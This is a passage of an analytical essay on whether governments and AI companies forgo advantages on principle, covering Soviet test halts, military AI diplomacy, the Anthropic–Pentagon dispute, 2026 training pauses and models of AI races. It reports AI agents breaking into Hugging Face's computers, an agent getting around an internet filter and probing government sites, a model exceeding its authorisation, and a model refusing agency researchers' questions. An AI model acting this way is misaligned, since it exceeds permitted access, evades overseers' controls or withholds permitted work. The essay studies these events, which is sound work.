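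The suspicion about missile defence was at least partly correct. Bidgood and Revill cite a 1986 Soviet paper that explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the arms race. But he also seems to have hated nuclear weapons. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, writes of his "inner moral repugnance" and suggests it left him with little interest in the details of his arsenal.

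Gorbachev did more than a simple trade would have required. In March 1986 he said the halt to nuclear testing would continue until the next American test (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*). The United States tested in April, but in May, after the Chernobyl disaster, he extended the halt anyway. In August, American analysts noted that he was making unusual efforts to justify it to the Soviet public, and thought he might be under pressure to resume testing (FBIS (1986)). In December the Soviet government said it had made "serious sacrifices" of its own security (Los Angeles Times (1986)). This was probably an exaggeration, since a pause in testing delays new warheads but leaves the old ones working. Still, the Soviet Union held back while its rival gained something every month, which is true of few other cases of restraint.

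The size of the sacrifice does not prove that Gorbachev acted on principle. A state that wants its rival's trust has a strategic reason to give up something major, because small gestures convince nobody. For this reason, Bidgood and Revill advise governments to choose unilateral steps that require a large sacrifice and are hard to reverse. In the two-state game, such a step could raise *p*, the rival's estimate of the chance that the other side will show restraint. A sacrifice made to win trust can therefore look the same as one made from conviction, at least until it has clearly failed.

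The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year. But its halt had helped to revive negotiations, and the two countries agreed on ways to measure each other's tests. The halt also strengthened the case of American opponents of testing, because supporters could no longer claim that the Soviets would never stop. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to suspend most American tests for a year, though the measure did not become law. Gorbachev declared another halt in October 1991. Congress forced President Bush to accept an American halt the following year, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

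### Did rivals supply the motive or the opportunity?

The best-known version of the sceptical reading comes from the law professor Derrick Bell, who argued that black Americans won the *Brown* case only because white Americans' interests had come to match their own, and that such gains are likely to shrink when those interests change. French emancipation fits his argument almost perfectly, as does the slow pace of school desegregation once the United States had a ruling it could advertise.

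But a government can usually serve its interests in more than one way. In the 1790s Britain was fighting in the same part of the Caribbean as France and was just as short of troops, but it bought about 13,000 slaves to serve as soldiers and kept slavery. Spain freed the rebels who fought for it and left everyone else enslaved. The Confederacy began enlisting slaves in the last weeks of its war without abolishing slavery. France and the Union chose general emancipation under similar pressure, and both had influential people who already thought slavery was wrong.

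The second reading, that rivalry gave such people leverage they had lacked, therefore explains something the first cannot. It also helps explain which gains lasted. Freed slaves in Haiti had weapons, black Americans increasingly had votes and lawyers, and the former colonies had governments of their own. They could defend what they had won after the rivalry faded. Nobody inside the Soviet Union had comparable power to maintain the test halt in 1987, so it depended on Gorbachev's patience.

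On either reading, these cases are not good examples of a state giving up a major advantage. Rivalry can give a government a reason to do the right thing when doing so helps it compete, but the "if we don't, they will" argument is about restraint that helps the rival. Only the Soviet halt to testing clearly involved such restraint, and it ended while the United States was still testing.

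## What have governments and companies given up so far in the AI race?

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests for 19 months while the United States kept testing. By contrast, no government was known by the end of November 2026 to have given up a major AI capability on principle. Governments had promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, debated limits on autonomous weapons and signed non-binding declarations. A few AI companies had given up more, including government business and weeks of training time.

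The European Union comes closest to having given up a major advantage on principle. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI that it considers incompatible with people's rights, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. The motive is clearly ethical, but the law exempts military and national security uses, and banning social scoring in Europe doesn't make any rival stronger.

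### American policy on autonomous weapons

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States has never renounced such weapons. A 2012 defence department directive, updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the department builds and fields them. The directive may slow some projects, but it doesn't rule any out.

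American policy has since become less restrained. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told his officials to write AI contracts that allow "any lawful use". The United States also joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions in late 2025 that called for more scrutiny of military AI, although most countries voted for them, according to *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI* (Tsagas, 2026).

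In February 2026 the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, though it had endorsed the documents from the two previous summits. The new declaration contained 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. China also refused, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's foreign ministry, later listed 45 supporters. The 2024 document had more than 60, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute.

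It is unclear why Washington and Beijing refused. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, an adviser to the summit, said some were uncomfortable with policies more concrete than those of earlier years. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but not stricter ones than their adversaries accepted. These explanations fit many of the countries that stayed away, but the two governments may have had other reasons.

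The countries that signed the declaration gave up very little. Ukraine, South Korea and Pakistan all have dangerous neighbours, and all endorsed it without having to cancel a single weapon. The refusals are more informative, because the two strongest military powers would not accept even an unenforceable promise.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The only limit on AI that both the United States and China have accepted in writing is that human beings, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting.

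The statement is much better evidence of prudence than of principle, because even a purely selfish government would have good reason to keep a person in charge of nuclear launches. A president who hands the decision to a machine loses control of his own arsenal, and a software error could start a war that destroys his country. Automatic launch does have some value, since it could guarantee retaliation after an attack that killed the country's leaders, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, for roughly that purpose. The statement also included no means of verification.

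Xi and President Donald Trump apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

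The Chinese version is vaguer and doesn't mention military operations, though it might cover them. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement would let both armies do most of what they want with AI. Commanders already order major operations, and machines could still pick individual targets once an operation had begun. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions people must make. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target takes part in the decision but has little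 chance to disagree.

Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. He was probably trying to reassure people that the United States had given up nothing, which seems to be true.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also agreed to keep talking about AI. In July 2026 Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to carry out the two leaders' consensus on AI (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)). Xi visited the White House in September and, by China's account, told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*). They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would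 meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After the Shenzhen meeting China announced that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

Xi has not publicly offered to stop or delay anything, so nobody has tested how much China would give up. China's official language sounds more cautious than Trump's, and people sometimes take it as a sign that China would slow down if the United States did. That may be true, but a country can try to prevent misuse and still build more powerful systems as fast as possible.

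Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These restrictions reduce American companies' sales and may slow AI development in China. The United States accepts the lost sales in order to stay ahead, so the restrictions aren't restraint in the sense used here. China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips that it is allowed to buy. Bessent says this is because it wants to develop its own chips, which would also be a competitive reason.

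### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the last real chance to start negotiating one before his deadline.

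In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The United States preferred to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules.

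The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended early on 21 November. Russian objections blocked the proposal for a binding treaty, according to the Guardian's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and a group of experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. Beatrice Fihn, a veteran disarmament campaigner, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Nakamitsu has a point, because earlier rounds had not even produced a mandate to draft an instrument. But the decision doesn't require any state to change what it builds or uses in the meantime.

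Most of the treaty's supporters have no autonomous weapons programme to give up. Ukraine is an exception, since it depends heavily on drones and is fighting a state that would exploit any limit on them. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. This may have been brave, but Ukraine may also have expected Russia to block the protocol, in which case its support required no sacrifice.

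China submitted a working paper to the talks in 2022 that proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features. They are lethal, they work without human control from start to finish, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they change their own behaviour in ways people did not expect. Few generals would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China could accept this ban and still build nearly every autonomous weapon an army might find useful.

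For now, most armies seem to keep a person in control. WGCU reports that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza, while AP cites activists who say that drones have already chosen and struck targets by themselves in a few cases. The technology has only recently become good enough to tempt anyone, so moral restraint shouldn't get most of the credit. Some experts quoted by WGCU think that weapons able to choose their own targets are just months away.

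### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the required security approvals, so it may have had little chance of winning anyway.

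Google never stopped working for the military altogether, and in 2022 it won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract. In February 2025 it removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In a company blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it.

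Google's pledge lasted nearly seven years and had real effects, at least at first. Palantir, a software company willing to do military work, took over much of Project Maven and built a large business on it. Google's restraint helped a competitor, as the "if we don't, they will" argument predicts, but that competitor was another American company, and the US military still got its software.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

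Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted access for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic refused to give way. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth barred its products from the department's contracts as a "supply chain risk", under laws that governments had mostly used against hostile or compromised suppliers.

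Anthropic had somewhat different reasons for its two conditions. That February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. He said current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he did not call such weapons wrong in themselves, and allowed that they might one day be critical for national defence. Anthropic was also willing to let the military use Claude for many other purposes, and Tsagas notes that American forces used it in the war with Iran.

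In the department's defense, an elected government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it may carry out, especially if the supplier's software might stop working during one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials told the court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation because it would break the company's terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

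In August a judge in California struck down one of the two designations, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, but the exclusion remained in force.

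Anthropic lost the contract and much of its business with other companies that work for the department. OpenAI gained an agreement to supply the department's classified networks, which it announced as Anthropic's talks were collapsing. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording but said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If those limits work as OpenAI says, Anthropic's refusal may have made them easier to obtain.

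The department lost access to a model that its forces had found useful in a war. This was probably the most valuable AI tool that any government gave up in 2026, and the department gave it up to avoid accepting a moral restriction. The dispute also shows that a company's restraint can fail even when foreign competitors aren't directly involved, because its own government can punish it and turn to another supplier.

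### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

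Anthropic's old promise was a unilateral renunciation, at least on paper, while the new one depends on what rivals are doing. The company is not known to have ever stopped training a model because of the old promise. It expected the promise to become burdensome and dropped it before it had caused the company to fall behind any rival.

### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

A few months later, companies did stop some of their training. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning,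 in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models in which they operated software tools. It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan for a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

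These pauses meet several of the five tests better than anything a government has done. OpenAI already had the training time and a new flagship model, both very valuable to it, and its strong competitors kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Nobody has shown how many customers OpenAI lost as a result.

But OpenAI paused mainly because it could not control its own systems. It also had a moral reason to stop, since their break-in had harmed another company. A selfish company would still have stopped, because another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws or damage to its own computers. OpenAI acted out of prudence, although it had to accept a loss that its competitors did not share.

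| Decision | What the company gave up | For how long | Did a rival gain? | Main reason for the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge | Some military contracts | Nearly seven years | Yes, Palantir | Ethical, under pressure from staff |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | A $200 million contract and related business | Since March 2026 | Yes, OpenAI | Ethical on surveillance, mostly reliability on weapons |
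| Anthropic's promise to pause | Nothing known | 2023 to February 2026 | No | Fear of losing control, until commercial pressure outweighed it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses | Some training | Two weeks to more than a month | Probably a little | Fear of losing control |
| OpenAI's autumn pause and shelved release | More training and a new model | From September 2026 | Probably | Fear of losing control |

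### Attempts to slow down together

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing three steps. Outside experts would work inside AI companies to evaluate their models, the companies would coordinate how fast they advanced, and governments would then cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to take the first step whatever its competitors did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right".

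Letting evaluators in is inconvenient and may expose secrets, but it doesn't slow a company down. The second step would slow it down, and no company has taken that step alone. Amodei proposed it as reciprocal restraint, which makes sense after what happened to his own company's unilateral promise. Companies would find this hard to arrange without the government's help, partly because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

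The US government has offered limited help. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord in which the companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing. No court can enforce the accord, and companies could keep every promise in it without delaying a model.

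Trump has been clear that he does not want the companies to slow down. At the Shenzhen summit in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", conceded that it had some bad elements to watch, and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Amodei's third step would need his administration's support.

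## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

The earlier cases are a poor guide to AI if it differs enough from everything states have renounced before. In Shenzhen, Trump praised AI in a way no American president would have praised anthrax or poison gas. A state that gave up one of those weapons lost one way of fighting. AI is also useful in medicine, science, transport and office work, so a government that held back from developing or using it could lose far more.

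### Why holding back may cost more this time

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who study arms control, compare AI to electricity because it can improve almost any weapon or industry. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that states' ability to control a technology depends on whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply it runs through the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

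One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware. This might make an arms race easier to monitor, but it would not slow it down.

Limits on AI would also weaken with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, worldwide and possibly for decades. It cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a limit on computing power would have to fall to 1/27 of its original level after three years to have the same effect. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smuggling and legal sales could leave so many chips untracked that governments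 could no longer stop AI development, even if they all agreed to. Inspectors in Antarctica don't have this problem, because a mine there will be as hard to hide in thirty years as it is now.

AI might also give its owner a decisive advantage. In the two-state game, a prize that large outweighed a moral objection that had been strong enough before. It is very uncertain whether AI could provide such an advantage. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, because the attacker could never test the plan properly and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its computers from outside networks. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and its security margin is wider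 than advocates of an AI race tend to assume.

Most of these difficulties apply to giving up AI in general, which hardly anyone proposes. The serious proposals concern the most powerful future systems, and a country that gave those up could still use weaker ones.

### Expected technologies that never came, or came late

Maas's Verfassungsblog essay argues against treating any technology as inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee stopped work on a national computer network that might have become an early internet. English builders went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Even AI may have arrived decades late, because money and hardware went to an approach other than the neural networks behind today's systems.

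These examples show that somebody has to want a technology, pay for it and feel free to use it. They are weaker evidence that states give up technologies on principle, and Maas finds genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public opinion behind only a few cases. He is also cautious about applying the cases to AI. In his view, states found it easier to stop unilaterally when a project needed years of work before it made any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Many companies are developing AI, and they sell what they build along the way.

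AI Impacts has tried to estimate the value of what people went without. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated. They include geoengineering, which means cooling the planet, for instance by releasing fine particles into the upper atmosphere, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

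| Technology | Estimated value of what people went without | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and activists opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, and some governments banned or tightly regulated it |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Boards that review the ethics of medical research |

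These estimates are rough, and AI Impacts is not consistent about them. Its companion essay, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, puts the annual loss from avoiding nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars in some countries. In addition, most of the value of geoengineering lies in the future, so nobody has gone without it yet.

The biggest doubt raised in the essay is how much Pfizer itself would have gained from earlier vaccines. They would have saved many lives, but Pfizer could not have charged for most of that benefit, so its gain may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can probably keep more of the value they create.

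The larger problem is that none of the three cases was about competition with a military rival. A country without nuclear power pays more for electricity, but it doesn't become easier to invade. The vaccine case comes closest, because governments were competing for vaccines in 2020, but nobody ran a challenge trial for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

That case also suggests how a government might refuse something it wants. An ethics board gets the blame if a volunteer dies and no credit if a vaccine arrives a month early, so it tends to say no. A regulator with similar incentives could hold up an AI model that its own government wanted. But the world can tolerate an occasional failure by nuclear regulators, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might do worldwide damage.

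Scientists can also keep a subject off limits for a long time, though perhaps only while few people work on it. For decades climate researchers mostly avoided geoengineering. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years. It is far too late to keep AI off limits like this.

### How belief in a race can start one

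Governments act on what they think their rivals are doing. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that the Germans were far from building a bomb, but the United States continued its project.

Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the 2025 collection, sees a similar danger with AI. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States will soon be able to disarm them, they may attack or race harder, even if disarming them is impossible. He advises the leading country not to oversell AI as a weapon, but admits that companies have good reason to oversell it to investors. In the two-state game, overselling lowers each side's confidence that the other will hold back.

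This argument has limits, since the United States and China really are competing over AI and each can see much of what the other is building. Better information might prevent some panic, but it would not remove their other reasons for competing.

### What a race does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. It works like this:

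1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

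Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.5 to it, because its AI works half the time and a rival's success is worth nothing, so it gains 0.005. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

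With *μ* still at 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, extra teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. Lower enmity reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take chances. The risk falls if capability matters more than willingness to take risks. When *μ* is 2, the two teams in the worked example would choose complete safety.

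In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite about knowledge. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Both arguments may be right, because Kreps worries about wars that begin by miscalculation, while Armstrong and colleagues model carelessness in the laboratory.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows what *μ* or *e* would be for the United States and China. The model also doesn't let teams stay out of the race. Its teams don't act on principle, and take precautions only because a disaster would leave them with nothing.

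### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The case for racing rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and show what follows.

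- China would have a strong reason to attack before an American project succeeded. The United States could avoid this by keeping the project secret, which would be very hard with such enormous data centres. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to be careful.
- An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. It would also have to improve extremely fast to leave every rival behind, which would give its makers little time to learn how to control it.
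- Whoever controlled it would have the same overwhelming power at home. An American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

They conclude that each country would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their published table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but their argument works only with the values given here.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, and even very imperfect verification could be good enough.

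That result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would show restraint.

Katzke and Futerman also describe how a frightened government might still choose to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China can control it, they would go ahead. A treaty that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would change their minds, so their decision depends largely on whether they could trust such a treaty.

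*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more mixed result. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If governments think it would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, both race, especially when they are almost level. In between, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the country behind takes the opportunity to race. This last possibility is a difficulty for Katzke and Futerman, because the leader's caution then helps its rival. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

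### Objections, including Chinese cheating

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. But this formula has no term for a disaster that harms both countries, which is Katzke and Futerman's worry. The paper makes a better point about timing, which is that a rival's lead is an immediate danger while loss of control may seem distant, and governments often deal with the nearest danger first.

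The trap also applies only to people who accept its assumptions. A government that expects AI to gradually strengthen its economy and army has less reason to fear a war over it and plenty of reason to keep building it. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Companies might then reach superintelligence through a series of profitable improvements, without any government deciding to race for it.

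The most common objection in Washington is that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it. They say China wants limits because it is behind and would catch up while others waited. They add that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, since the same model can draft both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. As precedents, they cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips and the machines that make them.

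The secret Soviet germ weapons programme supports their argument about cheating. American nuclear weapons limited what the Soviet Union could gain from it, but nothing is guaranteed to protect a country from a rival that secretly built a decisive AI. Versailles is a weaker example, because the other powers knew Germany was cheating and chose not to act, so inspections had not failed. Their own evidence also counts against export controls, their alternative to a treaty. They describe chips being smuggled into China and Chinese buyers renting computing power abroad, and a country that can get around export controls can keep racing with or without a treaty.

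Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would need data centres large enough to see from space, and that whistleblowers and auditors could help check the rest. They also think a country that understood the danger would have no motive to cheat. The first claim may be too confident. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a dangerous model could look much like one updating a search engine. The second claim holds only if Chinese leaders share a fear that many American leaders don't have.

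Each side may also suspect that a freeze would favour the other. Dodge and Hochberg think it would help China. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have drawn a lesson from the plan, which is that rivals are unlikely to think a deal fair if it locks in one country's lead. In AI, that country would be the United States, not China.

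### Fear for oneself and concern for others

Most of the case for slowing AI requires only that states be prudent, and Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that cooperation does not require them to put humanity first. They contrast this with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test.

If the dangers of AI are real and leaders believe in them, a pause would therefore be easier for a state to accept than Britain's sacrifice over the slave trade was. But convincing leaders is difficult, because experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, whereas the cruelty of the slave trade was well known by 1807. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its agents had broken into another company's computers.

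Principle becomes important when racing would be prudent. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government accepts a 10 percent risk of human extinction to avoid a 20 percent risk of Chinese dominance, which it considers just as bad for the United States. Most of the people it would put at risk live in other countries, and many of them might not think Chinese dominance nearly as bad as extinction. A government that cared about them as much as its own citizens would need a much stronger reason to race.

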